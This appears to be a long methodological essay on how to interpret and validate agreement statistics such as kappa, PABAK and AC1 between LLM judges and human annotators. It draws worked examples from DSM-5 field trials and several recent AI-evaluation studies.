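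However, the share of variance explained is not the share of labels that are right. In McHugh's worked example, two raters agree on 209 of 222 items, or 94%, with a reported kappa of 0.85. Squaring that kappa would imply that only 72% of the data are reliable. Elsewhere, the article equates a reliability of 0.50 to 0.60 with 40% to 50% of the data being wrong, but squaring those values would imply that 64% to 75% are wrong. A strict cut-off may well be sensible for a clinical laboratory, but this argument does not support it.

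Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha for content analysis, set even stricter limits. He recommends relying on labels only if alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. He also advises researchers to choose their standard according to how serious a wrong conclusion would be. Alpha is close to kappa when two raters use a label about equally often, so a judge with a kappa of 0.40 would usually fall well short of both limits.

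| Scale | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | fair | fair | moderate |
| Fleiss | poor | fair to good | fair to good |
| Cicchetti | poor | fair | fair |
| McHugh | minimal | weak | weak |
| Krippendorff (for alpha) | too low | too low | too low |

A researcher who reports "moderate agreement" without naming the scale could mean a kappa of 0.41 (Landis and Koch) or 0.79 (McHugh).

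### How one label can change the adjective

On a small validation subset, a single label can move kappa across a cut-off. Suppose a human annotator finds a behaviour in 20 of 40 transcripts. A judge that agrees with the annotator on 27 of the 40 has a kappa of 0.35. Agreement on 28 gives 0.40, and on 29 gives 0.45. Going from 27 to 28 changes the rating from "poor" to "fair" on Cicchetti's scale, and going from 28 to 29 changes it from "fair" to "moderate" on Landis and Koch's.

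The jumps are larger for rarer behaviours. If only 4 of the 40 transcripts show the behaviour, a judge that finds two of them and wrongly flags two others has a kappa of 0.44. Finding one more would raise its kappa to 0.63, which Landis and Koch call "substantial", and finding one fewer would lower it to 0.22, which is barely "fair".

Rounding can change which label a kappa gets. In the negotiation study, Gemini's kappa of 0.40 for coordination withdrawal is 0.396 before rounding. On Cicchetti's scale, 0.40 is "fair" but 0.396 is "poor".

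Gwet, who proposed AC1, argues in *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* that the adjective should depend on how precisely a study has estimated agreement. In Gwet's simulations, the usual method could rate agreement as "excellent" even when the raters labelled at random. Gwet instead calculates how likely the true value is to fall in each band, then chooses the highest level that it reaches with at least 95% probability. For the judge that agreed with the annotator on 28 of 40 transcripts, the probability that the true kappa is above 0.20 is only about 92%, so this rule rates the agreement as "slight", Landis and Koch's name for values up to 0.20. Gwet accepts Landis and Koch's scale for this purpose but rejects Fleiss's because its middle band is too wide, adding that very few people would accept a value of 0.40.

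### The dispute over the DSM-5 field trials

The best-documented dispute over low kappas concerns DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. Before publishing it, the association ran field trials to test whether two clinicians would independently give the same patient the same diagnosis.

In January 2012, the statistician Helena Kraemer and four colleagues working on the manual published the kappa values they thought reasonable to expect. Researchers were still analysing the trial results at the time, according to Psychiatric News. *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, a critical account from Mad in America, reports that Kraemer and her colleagues called a kappa above 0.8 "almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "cause for celebration". They considered 0.4 to 0.6 a "realistic goal" and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable.

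They argued mainly that psychiatry should not have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine. They cited studies in which clinicians examined the same patients separately. Kappa was 0.36 to 0.60 for anaemia diagnosed by looking at the lining of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections, and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives the results from eleven academic centres. Each patient had two ordinary clinical interviews with different clinicians, neither of whom knew of any earlier diagnosis. The trials used the intraclass kappa, which treats the two clinicians as interchangeable and is nearly the same as Scott's pi. These are some of the results for adults:

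| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59–0.75 | very good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27–0.54 | good |
| Schizophrenia, San Antonio site only | 0.39 | 0.15–0.58 | questionable |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20–0.35 | questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02–0.36 | questionable |

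Of the 23 diagnoses with sufficiently precise estimates, 14 had a kappa of at least 0.40, six were between 0.20 and 0.39, and three were lower. The range that Kraemer and colleagues had called acceptable was now labelled "questionable", and their "realistic goal" was now "good". Alcohol use disorder and schizophrenia in San Antonio therefore received different labels because their kappas differed by 0.01, even though the confidence interval for the first lies entirely inside the interval for the second.

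The value for depression is low in practical terms too. If 30% of patients receive the diagnosis, a kappa of 0.28 means that a second clinician would diagnose depression in about 50% of the patients the first clinician diagnosed with it, and in about 22% of the patients the first did not.

Some of the researchers behind the DSM-III field trial of the late 1970s objected to the thresholds before the results came out. Psychiatric researchers had traditionally followed Fleiss and treated values below 0.40 as poor. The DSM-III trial had reached an overall kappa of 0.66 for the main disorders when two clinicians interviewed patients separately, so the critics thought at least 0.6 was achievable in ordinary practice. They also pointed out that the skin-infection researchers had called their own values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". Mad in America later made the same complaint, that the standard had been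 lowered.

The defenders replied that the earlier trials had used easier designs. This is convincing for DSM-IV, whose trials used carefully selected patients, structured interviews and highly trained clinicians. Often the two clinicians rated a recording of the same interview. The reply is less convincing for DSM-III, which also used ordinary patients and ordinary interviews, with separate interviews for two thirds of the patients. But its clinicians chose which patients to include and were trusted to keep their diagnoses independent. Many of its diagnoses had fewer than six patients, and four kappas of 1.00 came from three or fewer cases each.

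Depression is a useful test of the reply because its definition had not changed since DSM-IV, so new criteria cannot explain its low kappa. The 2013 paper attributes the low kappa partly to including patients with several disorders, whom earlier trials had often excluded. One clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. The two would agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three.

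The critics seem right that accepting values of 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the standard. Kraemer and colleagues later defended such values mainly for rare disorders, but depression was not rare in the trials, where clinicians diagnosed it in 19% to 37% of patients, depending on the site. But the DSM-III figures were too imprecise, and the controls too loose, to establish that ordinary clinicians could reach 0.6.

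Researchers should be wary of using the DSM-5 thresholds to defend an LLM judge. The two clinicians interviewed the patient separately, and the patient might describe the symptoms differently each time. A judge and a human annotator read the same transcript, which removes that source of disagreement, so researchers should expect higher agreement from them. The 2013 paper also says that a kappa from 0.20 to 0.59 may mean that a single assessment is not enough for a diagnosis, even though it calls most of those values "good".

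### Cut-offs in recent judge studies

Some recent studies use cut-offs to decide which claims their judge's labels can support. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a simulated witness for lawyers to practise questioning, used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge its answers, and annotated a sample themselves. They consider a label strongly validated if its PABAK is at least 0.70. Between 0.60 and 0.69, they also want support from another chance-corrected statistic. They report labels below 0.60 but keep them out of their main claims. One such label, whether a witness stayed focused, had a PABAK of 0.16.

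A label that misses such a cut-off can pass it after researchers redefine it. In one test, a lawyer pressed a cooperative witness to accept personal blame, and the LLM judge sorted the answers into five types. PABAK was 0.31. When Vetticaden and colleagues merged the types into "full admission" and "anything else", PABAK rose to 0.84. This was reasonable because their main claim depended only on that distinction. The higher value does not support claims about how the witnesses avoided blame.

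The larger problem is that they apply the cut-off to PABAK. To pass this test, a witness had to avoid a full admission and stay in character. PABAK for the pass mark was 0.75, which counts as strong. But the human annotators failed six of the 48 witnesses, and the judge passed all six. With 48 items, a PABAK of 0.75 means there were exactly six disagreements, so these were the only ones. The judge must therefore have passed all 48 witnesses, which makes its kappa 0.

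Vetticaden and colleagues reread the six cases and concluded that the judge had followed the literal rule, which may be true. Even so, their main result, that 99% of the 300 witnesses passed, comes from the judge, while the annotators passed only 42 of 48 (87.5%). The second check, for values between 0.60 and 0.69, does not help much either. In both cases the supporting statistic was AC1, which is never lower than PABAK on the same labels.

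Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, fixed the cut-offs and their consequences before running any of the new judges. The study examined teams of AI agents planning a trip while one agent had the wrong destination. Three LLM judges labelled whether each output asserted a wrong value as its own or only reported that a teammate had given it. Rodrigues would have concluded that the judges could not measure this distinction at all if the Fleiss' kappa between them had been below 0.40, but it was 0.76.

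Judges can agree and still be wrong, so the plan also includes a human check. An annotator other than Rodrigues will label 120 outputs for six facts each, without using a model. The paper may describe the judges' score as checked against a human only if kappa between the annotator and the judges' majority is at least 0.60. Otherwise, it must report the annotator's rates next to the judges'. The annotator's labels are still pending.

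Committing to a cut-off in advance stops a researcher from choosing a lenient scale after seeing the result, although 0.60 is still a convention. Another rule in the plan is more closely tied to the study's conclusion because it limits the error in a rate that matters for that conclusion, whatever the kappa. Rodrigues will re-examine the main result using the annotator's labels if the annotator and the judges differ by more than 15 percentage points on how often teammates asserted the wrong destination when agents saw all of each other's outputs.

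### Does "moderate" mean usable?

It is tempting to argue that a judge's labels are usable because its kappa is moderate. But *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts show a behaviour, and two judges label all of them:

| | Cautious judge | Liberal judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 30 | 90 |
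| False flags | 8 | 179 |
| Missed cases | 70 | 10 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The cautious judge is much better for collecting clear examples, since 79% of its flags are correct. The liberal judge is better for finding as many cases as possible, because a person could read the 269 transcripts it flagged instead of all 1,000 and still see 90 of the 100 cases. Neither judge's flags give a good estimate of prevalence. The true figure is 10%, but the cautious judge flags 3.8% of transcripts and the liberal one flags 26.9%.

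Which judge is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed case is ten times as harmful as a false flag, the cautious judge's errors do about two and a half times as much total harm as the liberal judge's. If the reverse is true, the liberal judge's errors do twelve times as much total harm as the cautious judge's.

Because kappa depends on prevalence, the same judge can also fall into different categories on Landis and Koch's scale. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 has "moderate" agreement when half the transcripts show the behaviour and "fair" agreement when a tenth do.

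Rodrigues's study shows that two sets of labels can have "fair" or "moderate" agreement and still lead to different conclusions. The judge in an earlier version of the experiment had flagged every mention of a wrong value, including accurate reports of a teammate's mistake. Its flags had kappas of 0.36 to 0.41 with the three new judges' labels for wrong values that agents asserted as their own, which is "fair" to "moderate" agreement. Based on the original judge's flags, letting agents see all of each other's outputs raised the error rate by an estimated 27 percentage points. With the new labels, the estimated effect was a fall of 2 points, not distinguishable from zero.

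## How much a small validation subset can show

Every kappa is an estimate from a sample, and another sample from the same collection would give a different value. Researchers often don't report this uncertainty. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) searched informally for psychology articles that reported how well language models had classified text, and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty. Yao and colleagues give none for the negotiation labels, although each of their kappas comes from only 40 rounds.

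### The standard error of kappa

A simple approximation for the standard error is

SE(κ) ≈ √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / n] / (1 − expected agreement)

The square root is the usual standard error of a percentage from n items, and the division converts it to kappa's scale. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Take a judge that agrees with a human annotator on 70% of items, when both use the label for half of them. Expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.40. The uncertainty depends on the number of items:

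| Items | Standard error | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.145 | 0.12–0.68 |
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.22–0.58 |
| 200 | 0.065 | 0.27–0.53 |
| 400 | 0.046 | 0.31–0.49 |

With 40 items, the confidence interval around a kappa near 0.40 runs from "slight" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. It rules out chance-level and near-perfect agreement, but not much in between. Halving its width requires four times as many items.

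The formula treats expected agreement as known and assumes errors are equally likely in both directions. Both assumptions are unsafe when there are few items or the label is rare. In the negotiation study, the human annotator found threatening language in two of the 40 rounds and Gemini found it in three, for a kappa of 0.79. The formula gives an interval of 0.38 to 1.20, although kappa cannot exceed 1. If the judge and the human agree on every item, the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a judge that is wrong on 5% of items has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 40 items.

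A bootstrap gives an interval without the formula. Software draws transcripts at random from the validation subset, putting each one back, until it has drawn as many as the subset contains. It calculates kappa from all the labelled items in the drawn transcripts, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) used a bootstrap for human examiners who scored Thai bar exam essays. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36, but with only 15 items to resample, the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.71.

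Bootstrap intervals can be unreliable for small samples, because resampling can only reuse the items in the sample. Zhang and Coston's judge never flagged an inaccurate explanation in 105 responses, so every resample would give a kappa of 0 and the interval would have no width. In simulations of F1 with 30 to 100 texts and a prevalence of 10%, Anglin found that the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals rarely contained the true value even 90% of the time. Adding one imaginary item to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix before resampling mostly fixed this. Anglin did not test kappa, but kappa is calculated from the same four cells, so it probably has the same problem. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

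Resampling whole transcripts still seems the best general choice for kappa, because it accounts for the links between items from the same transcript. But with only a few dozen items, researchers should add the imaginary items and assume the true uncertainty may be larger than the interval indicates.

### Several items from one transcript

The 40 rounds in the negotiation study came from only ten games. The judge read each game as a whole and labelled its four rounds together, so if it got an agent's plan wrong in one round, it may well have made the same mistake in the next. Researchers therefore learn less about the judge from four rounds of one game than from four rounds of different games.

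Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which for groups of equal size is

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

B is the number of items per transcript, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which here measures how similar the judge's accuracy is on items from the same transcript. It is 0 if the items are independent and 1 if the judge gets either all or none of the items in each transcript right. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

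Yao and colleagues do not report an intraclass correlation. If it were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6, and 40 rounds would carry as much information as 25 independent ones. The interval around a kappa of 0.40 would then widen from 0.12–0.68 to 0.04–0.76. Anglin recommends a further adjustment when there are few groups. With ten games, that adjustment would widen the interval to about −0.01 to 0.81.

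Labelling more items from the same transcripts soon adds little information. With the same correlation, 1,000 messages from ten transcripts would be worth about 48 independent messages, and labelling more from those ten could never raise that above 50. Researchers who can label 40 items should therefore take them from 40 transcripts if possible, though this means more reading.

Anglin also simulated texts grouped by author. With about three texts per author, a bootstrap that ignored authorship produced 95% intervals that contained the true value about 92% of the time. Resampling whole authors, with the imaginary items added, brought this close to 95%. With about 30 texts per author and fewer than 20 authors, resampling authors alone was not enough. Resampling the authors first and then the texts within each author worked better. This two-step method also suits a subset with many messages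 from a few transcripts.

### Counting the positives

Sensitivity depends only on the items that show the behaviour, and there may be very few. At a prevalence of 15%, a random sample of 40 items contains six of them on average, but could easily contain as few as two or as many as eleven.

The human annotator in the negotiation study found six rounds with misalignment recovery, and Opus caught five of them. Its estimated sensitivity is 83%, but the Wilson interval (one of the methods Anglin recommends for proportions) runs from 44% to 97%. Anglin's figures for planning a sample imply that estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 positive items. To contain that many, a random sample would need about 400 items if the prevalence is 15%, or 1,200 if it is 5%.

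The next table shows how little we can learn about each label from the 40 rounds. The intervals are calculated with the simple formula, counting the 40 rounds as 25 independent ones, and their upper limits are capped at 1.

| Label | Rounds the human marked | Kappa | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned mental models | 16 | 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.87 |
| Agreement abandonment | 8 | 0.63 | 0.24 to 1 |
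| Coordination withdrawal | 17 | 0.70 | 0.42 to 0.98 |
| Domain specialization | 4 | 0.53 | −0.11 to 1 |
| Misalignment recovery | 6 | 0.30 | −0.12 to 0.72 |
| Voluntary project disclosure | 20 | 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.80 |
| Fairness appeal | 8 | 0.66 | 0.30 to 1 |
| Threatening language | 2 | 0.79 | 0.27 to 1 |

As Yao and colleagues report, kappa in the sample is about 0.40 or higher for every label except misalignment recovery. But only coordination withdrawal has an interval entirely above 0.40, even if all 40 rounds are treated as independent.

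Even a tiny subset can reveal a judge that is badly wrong. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of agents that do more than users asked for, checked each of its specialised judges against reviewers on ten cases. It describes this check as a way to detect substantial errors, not to put tight limits on them. One judge agreed with the reviewers on 7 of the 10 cases. If those cases had been a random sample, the true agreement rate could have been anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

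### Choosing the judge on the same items

A validation subset gives a fair estimate only if nobody has used it to choose or improve the judge. Suppose researchers test two judges on the same 40 items and report the better result. If both judges have a true kappa of 0.40, one will usually score higher by chance, and the reported kappa would average about 0.48. If the researchers chose the best of five equally good prompts instead, it would average about 0.57. These figures assume that the judges' errors are unrelated, and the inflation is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes.

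The negotiation study may have this problem. Yao and colleagues tested both Gemini and Opus on three labels. Opus had the higher kappa on the 40 rounds for all three, and they used it for those labels in the final dataset. They call the 40 rounds "held-out", but they do not report testing the final combination of judges on any other set.

If the researchers had already decided to use a specialist judge for these labels, the comparison did not inflate the reported values. If they decided after seeing the results, the three values are probably too high. Choosing the better of two judges would add at most about 0.08 to the kappa for voluntary project disclosure, enough to raise it from below 0.40 to 0.45. The judges also used different codebook versions (3 for Gemini and 6 for Opus), and the paper does not report which rounds the researchers used to revise the codebooks. If any of those rounds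 were among the 40, the inflation could be larger.

The solution is to divide the labelled items into a development set and a test set, and to use the test set only once, after all choices are final. All items from the same transcript should go in the same set. Otherwise, researchers may tune the prompt to the quirks of one game and then test it on another round of that game. Arawjo notes that software for building LLM judges rarely keeps development and test data separate.

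Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on business tasks such as refunds and booking changes, with a language model playing the customer. They wanted to know how often the simulated customer made up facts that mattered to the task. Two people labelled 40 of the customer's messages, discussed their disagreements and clarified the codebook. The researchers then left these 40 out of the validation sample of 120 messages. The sample came from 118 conversations, so clustering was hardly a problem.

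### Sampling by the judge's own labels

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 label 19,390 customer messages and debate the ones they disagreed on. The two models flagged 1,227 messages (6.3%) as containing an invention or contradiction, cleared 18,106, and could not settle 57. Two human reviewers then labelled a sample of 60 flagged and 60 cleared messages without seeing the models' labels. One reviewer confirmed only 32 of the 60 flags and the other only 30, but both agreed with all 60 clearances.

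This design provided enough flagged messages to show that about half of the flags were wrong. A random sample of 120 would have contained only seven or eight flags, too few to discover this. But flagged messages make up half of the sample and only 6.3% of the collection, so most other figures from the sample do not apply to the collection. Li and colleagues warn that the sample does not directly estimate how common the inventions were.

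To correct for this, researchers can weight each item by how common its type is in the collection compared with the sample. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) gives the formula in a study of matching patients to clinical trials:

weight = (type's share of the collection) / (type's share of the sample)

Kappa then uses the weighted observed and expected agreement. In Li and colleagues' sample, each flagged message represents about 20 messages in the collection, and each cleared one represents about 300. The correction makes a large difference to the first reviewer's results:

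| | Balanced sample | Weighted to the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the reviewer marked as inventions | 27% | 3.4% |
| Agreement with the models | 77% | 97% |
| Specificity | 68% | 97% |
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The mix of items in a subset usually affects specificity less than it affects kappa, but only when researchers choose items by whether they show the behaviour. Choosing items by the judge's label also changes how many of the judge's mistakes end up in the sample.

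The corrected kappa of 0.68 could be too high. The reviewers found no missed inventions among 60 cleared messages, but the true rate could still be as high as 6%, which would mean nearly 1,100 missed messages in the collection. The models would then have found fewer than 40% of all the inventions, and kappa would be about 0.40. Li and colleagues would need to check many more cleared messages, rather than more flagged ones, to reduce this uncertainty.

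Weighting can also lower kappa. *Asking Back* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 and 0.78 for two labels on a sample with equal numbers of positive and negative verdicts, and both drop after weighting. Suppose that 3.7% of a judge's verdicts in the full collection are positive, and that 8% of its positive verdicts and 8% of its negative verdicts are wrong. Its kappa would be 0.84 on a balanced sample but only about 0.43 in the full collection, where 8% of the many negative verdicts is a large number of missed positive items. The paper correctly attributes the drop to the way kappa responds to imbalance, but in this example the judge would also miss more than two thirds of the positive items.

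Uneven sampling can also distort comparisons between groups. For *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), people rated 168 images, seven for each combination of experimental group and judge score. Without weighting, the estimate of how far the judge's ratings differed from the humans' was off by more than 0.38 points in one group. That error is large relative to the four annotators' average ratings, which were between 0.82 and 1.26.

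### Showing reviewers the judge's labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers that tested how reviewing an LLM's labels, instead of labelling items from scratch, affects the labels people give.

The main dataset was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, with a codebook of 20 labels. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group of annotators worked without help. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a list, as a list described as coming from AI, or already highlighted.

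When annotators worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels it had suggested. This rose to between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 against the independent labels to 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels had not changed. The results for single labels changed even more. For example, annotators found four quotes in which somebody based a vaccination decision on data when they worked without suggestions, and 19 when they had a list of them.

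The suggestions may have reminded people of labels they had overlooked, which would make some of the assisted labels better. But this cannot explain the whole effect. When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1, Llama's F1 score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models often disagreed (the F1 score between them was only 0.62), so people were moving towards whichever model's suggestions they saw.

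The annotators were crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and experts might resist the suggestions more. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds for those who didn't, but they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

Even a much weaker effect would matter for a kappa near 0.40. Suppose an annotator working independently would disagree with the judge on 12 of 40 items, giving a kappa of 0.40. If seeing the judge's labels persuaded the annotator to adopt them on 6 of those 12 items, kappa would rise to 0.70.

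Reviewing only the disagreements afterwards is a milder form of the same problem. It can only raise agreement, because items on which the judge and the human made the same mistake are not rechecked. Li and colleagues avoided this by having their two reviewers settle their disagreements with each other without seeing the models' labels. Researchers who want to discuss the judge's reasons with annotators can first record the independent labels and calculate kappa from those.

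### Pooling labels

A single kappa for a whole codebook can hide labels on which the judge and the human barely agree. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to label agents' actions in 947,383 steps from 27,803 transcripts, using the ten broad actions in Gao and colleagues' codebook. One person annotated 56 steps from eight transcripts to check the labels. If the intraclass correlation were 0.2, those 56 steps would provide about as much information as 25 independent steps.

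| Action | Kappa | Steps the judge marked | Steps the human marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.43 | 5 | 11 |
| Executing | 0.25 | 34 | 41 |
| Deciding | 0.24 | 3 | 4 |
| Planning | 0.22 | 22 | 11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 | 18 | 8 |
| Grounding | 0.11 | 23 | 16 |
| Memory | 0.00 | 0 | 13 |
| Reflection | −0.06 | 2 | 6 |
| Evaluating | −0.16 | 9 | 7 |
| Learning | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| All 560 decisions pooled | 0.30 | 116 | 117 |

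The pooled kappa of 0.30 is higher than the kappa for every action except retrieval. The counts also imply that the human and the judge never marked the same step as evaluating or as reflection. The human found use of memory in 13 steps, and the judge found it in none. The label totals, 117 and 116, are almost equal only because the judge overused some labels and underused others by nearly the same amount.

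Pooling raises kappa here because some actions are much more common than others. The pooled calculation assumes that each rater uses every label at the same average rate, about 21%. Both raters marked executing in most steps and learning in none, so they get credit for knowing which actions are common, even if they disagree about which steps contain them. Calculating expected agreement separately for each action and averaging the results would reduce the overall kappa from 0.30 to 0.15.

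Gao and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.74 between a language model and their primary coder for the same ten actions, but the items they coded were single sentences describing agents. Good agreement on tidy sentences evidently does not guarantee good agreement on real transcripts, although the two checks also differed in other ways, such as how many labels an item could have.

The weak labels matter because Zhao and colleagues draw conclusions about particular behaviours. For example, they report that newer models are more "planful", a trait they derive partly from the planning label. The relevant kappa is that label's 0.22, not 0.30, and the judge marked planning twice as often as the human did.

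In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbots' responses to users showing signs of psychosis, the judge Kimi had an overall kappa of 0.56 with the human consensus, but only 0.34 on its weakest criterion. Separate figures for each criterion or category are more useful than an overall figure, but they need more data. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a human labelled 200 responses, five times as many items as in the negotiation study, and most categories of harm still had too few examples for reliable estimates.

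## When the human annotators disagree with one another

A kappa between a judge and a human reflects the human's mistakes as well as the judge's. Suppose a judge has a kappa of 0.40 with a human annotator. If two humans have a kappa of 0.80 with each other on the same items, the judge is clearly worse than a second human would be. If the two humans reach only 0.40, the judge agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. Yao and colleagues' table for the negotiation study has only one column of human labels, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

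People cite disagreement between annotators both to criticise LLM judges and to defend them. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on OpenAI's study of the same name, criticises the study for checking its classifiers on only 149 conversations and notes that the human annotators often disagreed. Other researchers attribute their judge's low kappa to human disagreement. Either argument can be right, depending on why the annotators disagree.

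### Working back from agreement to accuracy

Suppose that each transcript either shows a behaviour or does not, and that each rater detects this imperfectly. If the raters' mistakes are unrelated, their labels are correlated only because both depend on the truth. A short derivation, with θ for the true prevalence and J for Youden's J as before, gives the size of that correlation:

1. The covariance between one rater's labels and the truth is θ(1 − θ)J.
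2. The covariance between the two raters' labels is θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂.
3. Dividing each covariance by the two standard deviations involved turns it into a correlation. The variance of the truth is θ(1 − θ), so the terms cancel to leave

correlation between the raters = (rater 1's correlation with the truth) × (rater 2's correlation with the truth)

Kappa equals the correlation between two raters' labels when both raters use the label equally often. If they are also equally good, a kappa of 0.40 implies that each rater's labels have a correlation of √0.40, or about 0.63, with the truth. Errors in both sets of labels weaken the correlation between them, an effect that Charles Spearman described in 1904 and statisticians call attenuation.

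The table applies this to a judge that has a kappa of 0.40 with each of two human annotators. The accuracy columns assume that half the transcripts show the behaviour and that raters make false positives and false negatives equally often.

| Kappa between the humans | Human's correlation with the truth | Judge's correlation with the truth | Human accuracy | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 95% | 72% |
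| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 89% | 76% |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 72% | 95% |

A judge's kappa with humans can be higher than the humans' kappa with one another. A judge that made no mistakes would have a kappa of about 0.63 with humans who agree at 0.40. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, crowdworkers agreed with an automated scorer at 0.45 but with each other at only 0.27. If the crowdworkers' and scorer's mistakes were all unrelated, each crowdworker's labels would have a correlation of about 0.52 with the truth, and the scorer's about 0.87.

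The study also reports that when two crowdworkers gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question, the scorer's answer matched theirs 84% of the time. This figure can be calculated from the pairwise agreement rates, so it is not further evidence for the scorer. With three raters (two crowdworkers and the scorer) and two labels, at least two raters always agree, so the three pairwise rates add up to 1 plus twice the share of items on which all three agree. Dividing that share by the rate at which the two crowdworkers agree gives the 84%.

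The calculation assumes that the raters are equally accurate, which researchers cannot check with only one human. A kappa of 0.40 fits two raters whose labels each correlate at 0.63 with the true labels, but it also fits a perfect judge and a human with a correlation of 0.40, or the reverse. The calculation also assumes that the raters' mistakes are unrelated. If the judge and the humans all mistake a polite "I see your point" for a change of mind, their shared mistake raises agreement, and the calculation overestimates their accuracy.

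### Comparing the same items

Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, tested whether language models abandon a position when a user attacks it with philosophical arguments. One such argument is that the model has no lasting self, so its earlier commitments do not bind it. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with and without these arguments and labelled the model as holding its position, partly giving in or fully giving in.

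Two humans labelled the same 30 items. Their kappa on whether the model held its position or gave in at all was 0.395, and the judge's kappa with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. Au and Noronha conclude that the errors come mainly from ambiguity near the boundary, not from a systematic failure of the judge. But with only 30 items, the 95% interval around the human–human kappa runs from about 0.06 to 0.73, so the true value could be far below the judge's or well above it.

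Their larger comparison gives better evidence of ambiguity. The judge and the first annotator disagreed about whether the model gave in on 34 of 152 items, and in 30 of those disagreements one chose "held" and the other chose "partly gave in". However, Au and Noronha acknowledge that their scoring mixes hedging with changing position. A judge that systematically treated hedges as concessions would make most of its mistakes at that boundary. Separate labels for hedging and changing position would help distinguish the two explanations.

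The judge's kappa of 0.514 on all 152 items can't be fairly compared with the humans' 0.395, which was measured on a different set of items. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* has the same problem. One of its labels recorded whether a chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim after a user disagreed. On this label, the judge and one expert had a kappa of 0.52 on 320 responses, and two experts had a kappa of 0.54 on 100 of those responses. The paper interprets the similar kappas as a sign that the distinction itself is difficult.

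The results for the 100 shared responses look much worse for the judge. The two experts agreed on 69, and the judge chose the same label on 31 of those (44.9%). On the 31 responses where the experts disagreed, it could match at most one of them, so its average agreement with the experts was at most 46.5%, compared with 69% between the experts. This is hard to reconcile with its 70.9% agreement with the first expert on the full 320. Either the judge did much worse on these responses than on the rest, or one of the published figures is wrong.

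Merging the four outcomes into "kept" and "dropped" raised kappa to 0.67, both between the humans and between the judge and the human. The judge matched 85.2% of the labels on which the experts agreed. The simpler label supports claims about whether chatbots stand by what they said, but not about how much they revised it.

### When equal agreement hides a difference

A judge can look as good as a human on percent agreement even when it is much less likely to find the behaviour. Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPrivus*, looked for privacy problems in "skills", packages of instructions and code that people install to extend AI assistants. Their judge labelled each "data move", such as sending a health question to an outside company, as appropriate or a violation. Three doctoral students labelled 311 moves from 21 skills without seeing the judge's verdicts.

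The students agreed with each other on 83.4% of moves, and the judge agreed with them on 83.2%. But kappa averaged 0.478 between students and only 0.346 between the judge and a student. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues attribute the modest kappas to borderline cases and to the fact that a large majority of moves were appropriate. Both would also lower kappa between students, so neither explains why the judge's kappa is lower.

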